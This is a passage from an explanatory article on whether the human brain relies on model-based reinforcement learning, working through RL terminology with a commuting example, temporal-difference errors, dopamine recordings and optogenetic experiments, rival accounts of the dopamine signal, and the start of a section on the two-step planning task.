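# Model-based reinforcement learning in the human brain, and whether other algorithms could match its planning and judgement

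## Reinforcement learning, and what would count as doing without it

Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning in which the rewards that follow a behaviour change how likely that behaviour is later. Psychologists studied it in animals long before computer scientists built machines that do it, and neuroscientists have since looked for the same mechanisms in the brain. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the human brain combines RL with a learned model of the world, and that this combination is how people invent new fields, pursue projects for years and judge which ideas deserve the effort. Other algorithms also produce clever behaviour, whether by copying skilled people, searching for plans that meet a fixed objective, or repeatedly varying candidate solutions and keeping the best. Whether any of these could match human planning and judgement without RL depends partly on evidence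 and partly on how those terms are defined.

Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a good example of the behaviour that needs explaining. Pierre de Fermat's claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2 had resisted proof for more than 350 years. Wiles worked on it alone and in secret in his attic for seven years, according to Nautilus (2015), and presented a proof at a conference in Cambridge in June 1993. According to his official Abel Prize biography (2016), he had earlier worked on elliptic curves, then on modular forms, then with Barry Mazur on a conjecture in Iwasawa theory, and was not actively trying to prove Fermat's theorem in those years.

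Around 1985 the mathematician Gerhard Frey observed that a counterexample to Fermat would give rise to an elliptic curve so peculiar that its existence would seem to contradict some deep conjectures. Kenneth Ribet proved that Frey was right, which reduced the problem to a question about elliptic curves, as the Rutgers University page *Fermat's Last Theorem* explains. Elliptic curves were Wiles's own field. Near the end of the work, while casually looking at a paper of Mazur's, he noticed a sentence about a nineteenth-century construction, and by teatime he was convinced that it would handle the last family of cases. It nearly did, but an error turned up a few months after he announced the proof. By the autumn of 1994 some experts expected at least three more years of hard work and others doubted that anyone would fill the gap, according to a lecture text from Gresham College (1995), but Wiles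 had filled it by October.

Some process led him to choose this problem over others, drop methods that weren't working, spend an afternoon on one sentence in a paper, and keep going through the year when his famous proof had a gap in it. Nobody was paying him for each lemma, and he couldn't copy the proof from someone who had already found it. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Byrnes (2026) argues that random actions would essentially never produce a feat like this, so something must explain how the right ones are found. He thinks only two explanations work in practice: either the system searches for actions that bring about what it wants, or it has learned to do what skilled humans would do.

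### The vocabulary, on a drive to work

The terms of RL are easier to learn from a smaller problem, such as choosing a route to work. A woman drives to work each morning and can turn left towards a bridge or right towards a ring road.

Her *state* is everything about her situation that matters to the choice, such as where she is, the time and the weather. Her *actions* are the turns she can make. The *reward* is a number for how good or bad each moment is, here −1 for every minute on the road. Her *policy* is her rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "at the end of my street, go left". A *value function* is a learned estimate of the total future reward to expect from a situation, action or plan. If the bridge is 5 minutes away and the office is 20 minutes beyond it, being at the bridge has a value of −20 and turning left at the end of her street has a value of −25. The ring road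 takes 35 minutes, so turning right has a value of −35. The immediate reward is the same on either road, so she needs the values to choose between the turns.

A *world model* is a learned ability to predict what will happen, including what will follow from one's own actions, such as that going left leads to the bridge and the bridge leads into town. Many RL systems also have an *actor*, which proposes actions or thoughts, and a *critic*, which estimates their value. If going left works out worse than the critic estimated, the shortfall (a reward-prediction error) lowers the estimate and makes the actor less likely to propose going left again.

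Now suppose the radio announces that the bridge has closed for repairs, and that the detour adds 30 minutes. A purely *model-free* learner stores how good actions have proved, without predicting what they lead to. She can't use the news, because she has no stored predictions for it to change, so she turns left and the trip takes 55 minutes. If she moves a stored value one fifth of the way towards each new outcome, "left" falls from −25 to −31 after the first bad morning and to −35.8 after the second, and she tries the ring road only on the third. A *model-based* learner changes one link in her world model, works out that left now takes 55 minutes, and turns right on the first morning.

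Model-free learning is useful because looking ahead takes a lot of time and computation. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) describes a model-based system as slow and computationally demanding but able to find good actions even in situations it has never met, and a model-free system as fast but dependent on previous experience. With K options at each of N decisions there are Kᴺ possible sequences, so a driver with two choices at each of thirty junctions faces more than a billion routes. A mathematician deciding what to work on each morning for seven years faces far more. Any planner facing so many sequences has to ignore nearly all of them, and needs some way of guessing which few are worth following.

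### Open-ended planning and judgement

Unlike driving to work, the competence at issue here has no known destination, or at least none that anyone supplied in advance. It requires choosing one's own subgoals, holding to them for months or years, telling promising ideas from poor ones, and building on one's own discoveries. Wiles did all four while working on one theorem. So do the people in Byrnes's two examples, a founder who starts, staffs and grows an innovative company over several years, and someone who creates a new scientific paradigm.

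Of the four, building on one's own discoveries is the easiest to underrate, because many systems keep learning in some sense. AI researchers call it *continual learning* when a learner's lasting knowledge and skills keep changing while it is in use. They often name it as a major missing component of current models, as the 2025 keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* notes. But the term covers very different things. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) observes that the field now largely treats continual learning as a problem of context management, which means deciding what information to give a model while it works. Even lasting change doesn't guarantee that a learner builds on its own discoveries. A postman who learns a new round every year is learning continually, but he doesn't need what he learned on his ninth round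 to learn his tenth. In *open-ended learning*, new knowledge builds on earlier new knowledge, without outside teaching and without a fixed end.

Time matters as well. According to the essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, AI laboratories are betting that training models on millions of automatically checkable tasks (usually called RL from verifiable rewards, or RLVR) will produce general problem-solving skill, including the ability to make progress on an open-ended task for weeks. Weeks would be a long time, but still a small fraction of seven years, and persisting with a task that somebody else set doesn't involve choosing the task.

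The definition is deliberately about performance. It has no clause about rewards or values, since otherwise the need for RL would follow from the definition and nobody would have to look at any evidence. It also does not require solitude. Wiles needed Frey, Ribet and Mazur, and humanity as a whole has gone much further than any one person: as Byrnes points out, people with the same brain design as their ancestors in Pleistocene Africa invented language, science and industry with nobody supplying the training data. (His thought experiment of learners left for centuries in a sealed box is a test for this collective version.)

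### Three meanings of "reinforcement learning"

People who disagree about whether the brain does RL often use the term in different senses. The oldest comes from psychology, and is what Thorndike (1911), in *Animal Intelligence*, called the law of effect. When an animal makes several responses to a situation, those closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with that situation, and so more likely when it recurs, while discomfort weakens the connection. Thorndike defined a satisfying state by the animal's behaviour, as one that it does nothing to avoid and often works to reach or keep. We can observe that a hungry cat seeks food, and then separately predict that it will more readily repeat whatever it did just before the food arrived, so the law is not quite circular.

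Thorndike's learners were about as model-free as a learner can be. On his early view, as the psychologist Eliot Hearst summarises it, they came to feel like making a particular response in a particular situation, without coming to expect anything. Thorndike saw that this leaves a problem with delay. He imagined four boxes in which turning a button opens the door after one, five, fifty or five hundred seconds. A cat, he wrote, would learn the one-second box fastest and would almost certainly never learn the five-hundred-second box. Wiles worked for something like 220 million seconds, or about seven years, before he had a finished proof, so the law of effect acting directly across that delay could not be what kept him going.

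The law of effect is also ambiguous. The claim that rewarded behaviours become more common is close to an axiom. *Variability, stability, and the law of effect* (2026) separates this claim from a less well established one, that reward also narrows the range of what an animal does. Some experiments indicate this narrowing, while others suggest that even dominant behaviours continue to rise and fall in frequency. The question matters for invention, because a learner whose repertoire only ever narrowed would be badly equipped to come up with anything new.

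The psychologist's sense is also extremely broad. The zoologist Adrian Horridge showed that headless cockroaches and locusts could still learn from the outcomes of their responses. In a typical experiment, researchers wired up two legs from different animals. One leg received a shock whenever it extended far enough to touch salt water, and the other received the same shocks at the same moments, regardless of its position. When the researchers later tested each leg separately, the leg that had controlled its own shocks flexed out of danger significantly more often. If RL means any learning from the outcomes of responses, then the human brain does RL, but so does a cockroach's leg, and saying so explains almost nothing about Wiles.

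In the textbook sense, RL is a problem before it is a method. The problem is a *Markov decision process*: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, and the rewards along the way. The learner usually starts out ignorant of those probabilities and has to act so as to maximise the expected *return*, the total of future rewards, which textbooks commonly write as

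G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Any method well suited to this problem is then an RL method. Behind the formula stands a bold hypothesis, that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single number.

The hypothesis has limits. Suppose the task is "always go in the same direction", so always-left and always-right both succeed and any mixture fails. For both to earn the maximum reward, left and right must be equally good at every junction. But then every mixture also earns the maximum, so no reward that depends only on the current state and action can express the task. The usual repair is to enlarge the state to include which way the traveller went first. Discounting also causes problems for long projects. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, a reward seven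 years away is worth less than a hundred-billionth of the same reward today. A brain that discounted like that would never start on Fermat's Last Theorem for the sake of the finished proof. It would need rewards along the way, such as the pleasure of an idea that works, or some other rule for weighing the future.

Engineers tend to use "RL" even more narrowly, for a family of named algorithms. Q-learning and Sarsa learn the values of actions, policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, and actor-critic methods do some of both. Each has its own update equations and often its own code. Somebody who works with these every day may take "the brain does RL" to mean that the brain runs one of them. Byrnes grants that the brain is not RL if the term covers exactly the algorithms that AI researchers currently publish under that name.

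### How much of the dispute is verbal

Much of the disagreement over whether the brain uses reinforcement learning (RL) is about the term, judging by an argument Byrnes had with a neuroscientist friend, Eli Sennesh. By Byrnes's summary, which Sennesh has not necessarily endorsed, Sennesh disliked the term because it suggests that reward is something in the environment, when the brain would have to build any such signal internally. He also disliked the implication that the brain maximises an exponentially discounted sum of future rewards in particular. Byrnes liked the term because anyone in AI who found brain-like algorithms on a code-sharing site would call them RL and use them on RL problems, and because psychologists used the word first. His solution was to replace "the brain's model-based RL system" with "the brain's Bellman-solving system" when talking to Sennesh, and he expected that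 they would then more or less agree.

The name refers to the mathematician Richard Bellman, in whose equation the value of where you are equals the reward you get now plus the (discounted) value of where you end up next. The driver's numbers fit it without any discount, since −25 at the end of her street is −5 for the stretch to the bridge plus −20 from there. Swapping the names removes Sennesh's complaint about where reward comes from, though the textbook framework never required reward to come from outside the body. It treats reward as external to the *agent* only in the sense that the agent cannot change it at will, and it allows that an animal computes reward internally. I think the complaint about discounting holds up better, if "Bellman-solving" still implies one particular way of adding up future rewards.

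The term "model-based" is also ambiguous. Many computer scientists take it to imply explicit rollouts, in which a program simulates the future one time step at a time. When a commenter objected on those grounds, Byrnes replied that he doesn't think the brain has such rollouts built in either, and that he was using the term more broadly. His minimal version of the claim is almost commonplace. People expect a toy shop to sell balls, change what they expect of a ball if it fails to bounce, and use those expectations when deciding what to buy. If someone drops the ball on their foot and it hurts, they probably won't do it again, and the idea of doing it will seem bad. Anyone who accepts all of that but denies that the brain does model-based RL disagrees with Byrnes only about terminology.

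That leaves three substantive questions. The first is whether the brain has one signal that works like reward, or several. Even computer scientists who stress the parallels between the brain and reinforcement learning think a single master signal is unlikely. The second is whether such signals train judgements about abstract ideas as well as about food and pain. The third is whether this training is necessary for open-ended work or is just the way evolution happened to do it.

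### Where to draw the line

To answer those questions, we need a definition of RL that excludes some algorithms. Here, an algorithm counts as RL if it uses reward to update its behaviour or value estimates, and as non-RL otherwise. *Selection by results* is the wider category of keeping or discarding ideas, plans or programs according to what they achieve.

Imitation learning falls outside both. It trains a system to produce what a demonstrator would have produced in the same situation, whether or not that turned out well. Language model pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text, is a form of imitation learning. Thorndike would have objected to the distinction, because he held that his laws account for all learning, including imitation. In his account, a child babbles, companions reward the sounds that resemble words, and matching somebody else's speech can itself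 become satisfying. He may have been right about children, but a program can adjust itself towards a recorded example without any reward, so the distinction holds for machines. The examples it copies may still reflect a good deal of selection, since the people who wrote the text had mostly discarded their worse ideas first.

Planning towards a fixed objective is not RL, although it does select options by their predicted results. A satnav compares routes by estimated arrival time and chooses the fastest, and its objective stays the same however unpleasant the journey is. The driver does something similar when she plans, but she counts as a reinforcement learner because her experience of good and bad mornings also changes her stored values. Some definitions put this boundary elsewhere. Kuperwajs and colleagues define model-based RL as learning a model of an environment's dynamics in order to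 plan, which would seem to include a satnav that had learned its own map.

Evolution also selects by results, but it selects whole candidates. An evolutionary algorithm runs each program or policy, scores it, keeps the best, and makes varied copies of those. It doesn't track which action in which situation led to the score, and no candidate needs to learn anything during its run. Evolution is still closely related to RL. Catania (1999), in *Thorndike's Legacy*, discusses the law of effect alongside Darwin, and one could fairly describe fitness as a reward that arrives once per lifetime. Calling evolution non-RL is a convention, but a useful one, because crediting individual steps allows a method to learn things within one lifetime that it couldn't learn by only selecting among whole candidates.

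Byrnes often draws the line elsewhere. His category of "consequentialism" groups RL with model-based planning, in contrast to imitation. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he writes of "RL agents, broadly construed", and includes in that camp Yann LeCun, who advocates planning with learned world models, as well as the RL pioneers Rich Sutton and David Silver. This grouping suits an argument about selection by results, but it can mislead in an argument about RL, because a proof that open-ended progress needs selection by results would not rule out planning or evolution as alternatives to RL.

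| Algorithm | Does reward update behaviour or value estimates? | Are options selected by their results? |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free RL | Yes | Yes, by results already experienced |
| Model-based RL | Yes | Yes, by experienced and predicted results |
| RL from verifiable rewards | Yes | Yes, by an automatic check |
| Imitation learning, including pretraining | No | No, though the demonstrator may have selected |
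| Planning towards a fixed objective | No | Yes, by predicted results |
| Evolution | No | Yes, by the score of each whole candidate |

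## Dopamine and the reward-prediction error

Neuroscientists have asked since the 1980s whether the brain has a signal that works like reward in RL, and most of their evidence concerns dopamine. A small population of neurons in the midbrain releases this chemical into the striatum (a forebrain structure that helps to select actions), the frontal cortex and other regions. The standard theory is that brief bursts and pauses in these neurons' firing signal a reward-prediction error, the difference between the reward received or now expected and the reward previously expected. Popular accounts often treat dopamine as pleasure, or as reward itself.

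### The temporal-difference error

The theory takes its mathematics from *temporal-difference (TD) learning*. Richard Sutton invented the method in the 1980s as a graduate student in psychology, when he was trying to turn models of Pavlovian conditioning into a machine learning algorithm, as Agüera y Arcas recounts in *What Is Intelligence?*. Suppose a learner moves from situation s to situation s′ and collects a reward r on the way. The error is

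δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V is the learned value of a situation and γ is the discount rate. The first two terms together make a fresh estimate of what s was worth. It is better informed than the old estimate V(s), because it includes one step of real experience. The learner then moves the old estimate part of the way towards the fresh one:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far each prediction error δ moves the value estimate. Once the estimates satisfy Bellman's equation, δ averages zero and they stop drifting.

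This rule is useful because the learner needn't wait for the final outcome to learn. If the driver reaches the bridge and finds a long queue, she can lower the value she assigns to the left turn before she knows when she will get to the office.

Suppose a thirsty monkey sees a light, waits a second, and then gets juice worth 10 units. In this example, α is ½, γ is 1, and every value starts at zero. The monkey learns values for two situations, "the light has just come on" and "the juice is due". The light comes on at unpredictable times, so the value of the moment before it stays at zero. On the first trial, the light produces no error, because the monkey hasn't yet learned that it predicts juice. The juice then produces an error of 10 − 0 = 10, and the value of "the juice is due" rises to 5. On the second trial, the juice produces an error of only 10 − 5 = 5. The step from the light to "the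 juice is due" now also produces an error, of 5 − 0 = 5, which raises the value of the light to 2.5. On the third trial, the light produces an error for the first time.

| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error during the wait | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 11 (no juice) | 9.9 | 0.1 | −10.0 |

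By the tenth trial, nearly all of the error has moved from the juice to the light. When the experimenter withholds the juice on the eleventh trial, the error at the time the juice was due is 0 − 10 = −10. The errors in each row add up to the juice the monkey got, so learning changes only the timing of the surprise.

This partly solves Thorndike's problem with delay. A TD learner can connect an action with a much later reward, provided that recognisable situations fill the gap, because reaching a valuable situation produces a positive error even when r is zero. However, in this simple form, value spreads back only one step per trial. A chain of a hundred steps would need a hundred repetitions before the first step gained any value, so this kind of learning would not explain a long piece of work completed only once, such as Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

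### What the neurons do

Wolfram Schultz's laboratory had been recording from single dopamine neurons in monkeys for about a decade when two theorists, Peter Dayan and Read Montague, noticed that the results looked like a TD error. In one task, the monkey touched a lever after a small light came on to get juice. Early in training, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, the monkey was reaching for the lever as soon as it saw the light, and the neurons fired at the light but no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got nothing, the neurons' firing dropped well below its usual rate at the time the juice should have come. These three responses correspond to trials 1, 10 and 11 in the table.

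The drop in firing is the most striking part because nothing happened in the outside world to trigger it. It came more than a second after the light, so something in the monkey's brain must have been keeping time. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) also mentions a test in which the juice came half a second early or late. The neurons fired when the juice arrived in both cases. If it was late, they also paused at the usual time, which they would not have done if they simply responded to juice.

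The dopamine responses matched the reward-prediction error well but not perfectly. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons showed these responses. New objects also set them off for the first few presentations, whether or not any reward followed. Puffs of air to the hand and drops of salt water in the mouth did not have the same effect, so the neurons seemed to signal rewards and their absence, while some other system handled pain. The neurons also responded the same way to apple and juice. Schultz and colleagues pointed out that an animal that learned only from such a signal might learn to approach food when it was thirsty, so other parts of the brain would have to keep track of which reward was which.

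*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* calls the 1997 paper a landmark and says the fit between the neurons' activity and the theory still impresses newcomers to the field. But the recordings showed only a correlation, and a signal can look exactly like the error in a learning algorithm without the brain learning from it.

### Whether the signal teaches

A good test adds a prediction error to a situation in which animals normally fail to learn because they have none. Psychologists have known of one such situation, called *blocking*, since the 1960s. If a rat has learned that a tone predicts food, and a light then starts to accompany the tone, the rat learns little or nothing about the light. The light precedes food just as reliably as the tone does, but the food is no longer surprising. In the equation, V is already correct, so δ is zero and the light gains no value.

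In *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) supplied the missing prediction error with optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons fire in response to laser light from an implanted fibre. Their rats spent about two weeks learning that a sound meant sugar water was available at a port in the wall. For four more days, a flashing lamp accompanied the sound, and one group received a one-second train of laser pulses to its dopamine neurons each time it got sugar water. A second group received the same pulses between trials. A third received them with the sugar water but lacked the gene that made its neurons respond to the laser.

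The next day the researchers showed the lamp alone. On the first presentation, rats whose dopamine neurons had fired along with the sugar water spent more time at the port than either of the other groups, so they had learned about a cue they should have ignored. The effect was brief, and when averaged over all three test presentations, the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance.

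The results were stronger when the reward was worse than expected. When the researchers replaced the sugar water with plain water or nothing, the control rats soon lost interest in the sound. Rats that received dopamine stimulation when they expected the sugar water kept going to the port, and some of the difference lasted into the next day, without further stimulation. The stimulation seems to have cancelled part of the negative prediction error that would normally have taught them to stop.

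Steinberg and colleagues tested whether the laser simply made the sugar water nicer. They gave rats grape and tropical punch flavours and paired only one with stimulation. The rats didn't come to prefer the paired flavour. They hadn't just grown fond of the port either, since they spent no more time there than the controls before the cue came on.

Later work supports the same conclusion. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes monkeys that saw two pictures, one followed by juice and the other by juice plus dopamine stimulation. Over 20 to 25 repetitions, they came to choose the second picture. The same review notes that switching dopamine neurons off makes animals avoid the place where it happened. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* reports that some mice keep pressing a lever for dopamine stimulation even when each press also shocks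 their feet. Together these experiments make a strong case that artificial dopamine bursts can drive learning, but they are weaker evidence that natural bursts drive most learning in ordinary life.

In humans, researchers mostly have to rely on drugs and brain scans. In *Dopamine-dependent prediction errors underpin reward-seeking behaviour in humans*, Pessiglione, Seymour and colleagues (2006) scanned 39 healthy people in three groups of 13. One group took a placebo, one took L-DOPA (which the body turns into dopamine) and one took haloperidol (which blocks dopamine receptors). Participants chose between pairs of abstract symbols. In one pair, the better symbol won £1 four times out of five and the worse one won £1 one time out of five. In another pair, the same odds applied to losing £1. Each choice led straight to its outcome, so the model's prediction error was the outcome minus the value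 of the chosen symbol, with no term for the value of a next situation.

People on L-DOPA won £66.70 on average and people on haloperidol won £61.00. Their losses, £26.70 and £28.90, did not differ significantly. In the striatum, responses to prediction errors about gains were larger under L-DOPA than under haloperidol. The researchers used the brain responses to estimate the effective value of a £1 win for each group. With the placebo group's value set at £1, it was £1.29 on L-DOPA and £0.71 on haloperidol. With those two values, the learning model reproduced the difference in people's choices.

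This result hasn't held up well. *L-DOPA and oxytocin influence the neural correlates of performance monitoring* points out that the groups were small and that L-DOPA increased the signal only in comparison with haloperidol, not with placebo. The same researchers had found that L-DOPA blunted the response to good surprises. *Dopamine regulates decision thresholds in human reinforcement learning in males* tested each of 31 men on both drugs and a placebo, and found little credible evidence of the earlier effects on learning from gains or on the error signal. Both drugs instead lowered the amount of evidence the men needed before making a choice. *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making* also found no drug effect on the error signal in 31 people, and cites another study that found none in 65. These studies used different doses and tasks, so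 they are not exact replications.

Another limitation of scans is that they measure changes in blood oxygen, which reflect metabolism in general. Schonberg (2010) warns that they do not measure dopamine release itself. The causal evidence that dopamine drives learning therefore comes mostly from rodents, with some from monkeys. The human evidence is consistent with it but adds less support than its fame suggests.

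### What the error changes

A dopamine neuron sends its output to many places at once. In the model of Schultz and colleagues, different cells can still learn different things from this one signal, because each connection changes by the learning rate times the recent activity of its input times the prediction error, δ. If the light was on and the tone was silent, a positive error strengthens the connections from cells that respond to the light and leaves the tone's connections unchanged.

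The wiring of the striatum would suit such a rule. Its neurons receive inputs from the cortex on tiny protrusions called spines, and dopamine axons contact the same spines. A burst of dopamine just after a cortical input has been active could therefore strengthen that particular input. Over many trials, this would make the situation that the cortex represents more likely to trigger the action that worked. It could also improve the prediction of reward in that situation. Different parts of the striatum may do these two jobs. In Pessiglione's task, activity in the lower (ventral) striatum distinguished symbols that predicted wins or losses from neutral ones, as a critic's would, while a region further back became active when the best choice required pressing a button.

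Dopamine's role in the prefrontal cortex is harder to interpret. It strongly affects working memory there, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Schultz and colleagues argued that prediction errors should mainly reach the regions that made the predictions, since otherwise one part of the cortex would have to learn from another part's wrong predictions.

A recent comparison of humans and macaques suggests that learning well depends on how the brain uses the error signal, as well as on the signal itself. In *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior*, Sang, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave both species a choice between two options, one always rewarded and the other never. The rewarded option changed from time to time, and a single missing reward was enough to reveal the change. Humans switched after 96 per cent of unrewarded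 choices and the three macaques after 71 per cent. Yet the brain regions whose activity followed the prediction error overlapped almost completely between the species.

The researchers then trained a classifier to predict from this error-related activity whether the individual would stay or switch on the next trial. It was right 69 per cent of the time for humans and 64 per cent for macaques. The largest differences between the species were in two prefrontal regions that researchers associate with monitoring conflict and adjusting strategy. One of them, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, contributed about seven times as much to the predictions in humans as in macaques. In a separate group of 84 people doing a noisier version of the task, a classifier could better work out the best next move from the prefrontal activity of those who played closest to the best strategy.

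Sang and colleagues conclude that flexible behaviour depends on how widely the prefrontal cortex reads out the prediction error. That may be right, but the evidence is correlational. People who understand the task will both play better and have different prefrontal activity, whichever causes the other. The finding still matters for any attempt to explain human planning by dopamine. If macaques have much the same error signal but don't prove theorems, then what is special about people must lie largely in how the rest of the brain uses that signal.

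### Many errors at once

In the 1997 theory, the dopamine signal is a single number, and differences between neurons are a nuisance. According to two later refinements, some of those differences carry information.

Dabney and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, proposed that dopamine neurons differ in how much weight they give to good and bad surprises. If a cue leads to either 0 or 10 drops of juice with equal chance, a balanced neuron learns to expect 5. An optimistic neuron that weighs good surprises four times as heavily as bad ones settles at 8, where the weighted surprises from the two outcomes are equal (4 × (10 − 8) = 8 − 0). A pessimistic neuron with the opposite weighting settles at 2. If 5 drops then arrive, the optimistic neuron pauses and the pessimistic one fires a burst. In recordings from mice, neurons did differ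 in the reward size at which they switched from pauses to bursts. A brain that can use signals from the whole population could distinguish a certain 5 drops from a gamble on 0 or 10, which it couldn't do from the average alone.

The second refinement is that dopamine neurons discount future rewards at different rates. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) trained mice on four odours that predicted water after different delays, from 0.6 to about 9.4 seconds. Some dopamine neurons responded strongly only to the odour with the shortest delay, while others responded gradually less as the delay grew. Across 50 neurons, the discount factor averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21.

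Neurons with different discount rates can together separate how large a reward is from how soon it will come. At a discount factor of 0.9 per second, 10 drops of water in two seconds and 9 drops in one second are both worth 8.1. At a factor of 0.5, they are worth 2.5 and 4.5. Comparing the responses of two neurons with these factors therefore shows which reward is due. The researchers could work out roughly when the water was due from the neurons' responses to an odour, and a model with only one discount factor generally did worse.

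The same mice also watched a virtual corridor move past as though they were travelling towards a reward. As the reward came nearer, some neurons fired faster and faster while others slowed down. Different discount factors could explain both patterns, because in a neuron that discounts steeply, the discounting outweighs the growth in value as the reward approaches. For 43 neurons recorded in both tasks, the discount factors estimated from each task had a correlation of 0.45, so the discount factor seems to be at least partly a property of the cell. In the same issue of *Nature*, *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues, 2025) also proposes that these neurons learn more than an average of discounted future reward.

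This partly answers the objection that the brain doesn't discount exponentially. People's choices usually fit a curve that falls steeply at first and then flattens, and a mixture of fast and slow exponentials produces such a curve. But the mixture doesn't help much with long projects, which would still need rewards along the way. At a discount factor of 0.56 per second, a reward ten seconds away keeps 0.3 per cent of its value, and even at 0.95 per second, a reward a minute away keeps only 5 per cent. Both tasks lasted only seconds, so animals may discount more slowly in slower tasks.

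### Rival accounts of the signal

One of the main challenges to the theory comes from Jeong and colleagues (2022), who argue in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* that dopamine does not carry a reward-prediction error at all. They propose that animals learn by looking backwards. A TD learner estimates how much juice tends to follow the light, whereas their learner starts when something important happens, such as the arrival of juice, and checks whether the light came before it more often than chance would predict. On this account, a burst of dopamine marks an event as important enough for the animal to look for its causes.

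They measured dopamine release in mice and found several results that they thought a TD error could not explain. When mice began receiving sugar water at random times, their dopamine response to it grew with experience, although the rewards were never predictable. They also did not see the response move gradually back from the reward to the cue, as the TD error does in the middle column of the table.

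A defender of TD learning can answer both points. Whether the error slides gradually from juice to light depends on how the brain represents the wait between them. The 1997 paper acknowledged that almost nothing was known about this. If the brain keeps a fading trace of the light and credits it directly when the juice arrives, the error jumps from juice to light and little of it appears at the times in between. The response to the sugar water may grow because r stands for its value to the mouse, and a mouse that has never tasted it may need time to learn that value. These replies are reasonable, and Masset and colleagues count it as a strength that extensions of the theory can explain so many apparent anomalies. But a sceptic could fairly object that a theory with an adjustable representation of time, adjustable rewards and a different discount rate for every neuron has become hard to refute.

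This dispute has less bearing on whether people do RL than one might expect. If Jeong and colleagues are right, the brain still changes its behaviour because of reward, but it uses a different calculation to do so.

In a milder challenge, researchers accept that dopamine signals a prediction error but dispute what the brain learns from it. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which researchers stimulated dopamine neurons while rats learned that one event followed another. The rats learned what the first event led to, even when neither event had any value, but the first event did not become valuable. The blocking experiment therefore has two possible explanations. Steinberg's rats may have gone to the port because the lamp had become attractive or because they had learned that it meant sugar water, and the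 test could not distinguish the two. *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information* (2025) reviews this line of work. If this interpretation is right, dopamine helps train the world model as well as the value function, which would fit a theory of model-based RL well.

*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet et al., 2025) describes a different kind of error. Greenstreet and colleagues trained mice to go left or right according to a sound, and recorded dopamine in the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part. The signal there was larger when the mouse's action was less predictable. If a mouse goes left one time in five when it hears a certain sound, then going left produces an error of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Once it nearly always goes left, the error is close to zero. The calculation doesn't include reward,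 so the signal strengthens whatever the mouse keeps doing.

This limits where the reward-prediction error applies but does not refute it, since dopamine elsewhere in the striatum still follows reward. Learning from reward and learning from repetition may even depend on each other. Repetition alone cannot identify which action is worth repeating, but once reward has made the right action common, repetition can turn it into a habit that needs no further reward. In the terms used here, learning from repetition is a non-RL algorithm, and it also relies on dopamine.

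The cognitive scientist Anne Collins extends a similar idea to people. In her experiments, participants learn by trial and error which button goes with which picture, and some rounds have more pictures than others. Collins argues that two processes explain the data better than the usual account, in which people gradually learn the value of each button for each picture. Working memory quickly stores which button was right, but only for a few pictures at once. A slow habit process makes people more likely to repeat whichever button they pressed for a picture, right or wrong. Learning is therefore worse with more pictures, and when memory is overloaded people tend to repeat their old mistakes. Neither process computes a reward-prediction error, but together they produce a learning curve similar to the one that learning from such errors would produce.

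Sang's results give this some support. When a single missing reward revealed the answer, a fixed rule (stay after a win, switch after a loss) described people's choices better than any gradual learning model. When rewards were noisy, a gradual model fitted best. This isn't conclusive, because a mixture of memory and habit can look like gradual learning. On the other hand, a few pictures with immediate, reliable feedback are about the best possible conditions for working memory.

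Collins's account doesn't affect the evidence from the monkey recordings or the rat experiments. But it weakens any inference from the shape of human learning curves to a prediction error in the brain, including the one in Pessiglione's study, where the model was built on the assumption that people were learning values. Memory plus habit is still RL in the broad sense, since reward changes what people do later, but neither part keeps a lasting estimate of how good anything is. If people learned from reward only in these two ways, Wiles's judgement that one line of attack was more promising than another would have to come from something other than learning from reward.

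## How people plan with a learned model of the world

The driver who heard that the bridge had closed could change her route at once because she knew where the other roads led. Rats seem to have such knowledge too. Kuperwajs and colleagues recount how the psychologist Edward Tolman found that rats build a mental map of a maze while exploring it freely, and can later use the map to head efficiently for a goal. But planning is hard to detect from behaviour because, in a stable environment, a well-practised habit and a good plan usually lead to the same action. Researchers therefore need a situation in which they lead to different actions.

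### The two-step task

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, used a simple gambling game now known as the *two-step task*. On each trial, the player chooses between two symbols, A and B. Choosing A leads to a pink screen 70 per cent of the time and a blue screen 30 per cent. Choosing B reverses these probabilities. Each screen then offers a choice between two more symbols, each with its own chance of paying out money. These chances drift slowly, so the player has to keep learning, but the probabilities of reaching each screen after choosing A or B never change.

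Suppose the better symbol on the pink screen currently pays out 80 per cent of the time, and the better one on the blue screen 30 per cent. If a payout counts as 1, the screens are worth 0.8 and 0.3. A model-based player works out the value of each first choice by averaging over where it leads:

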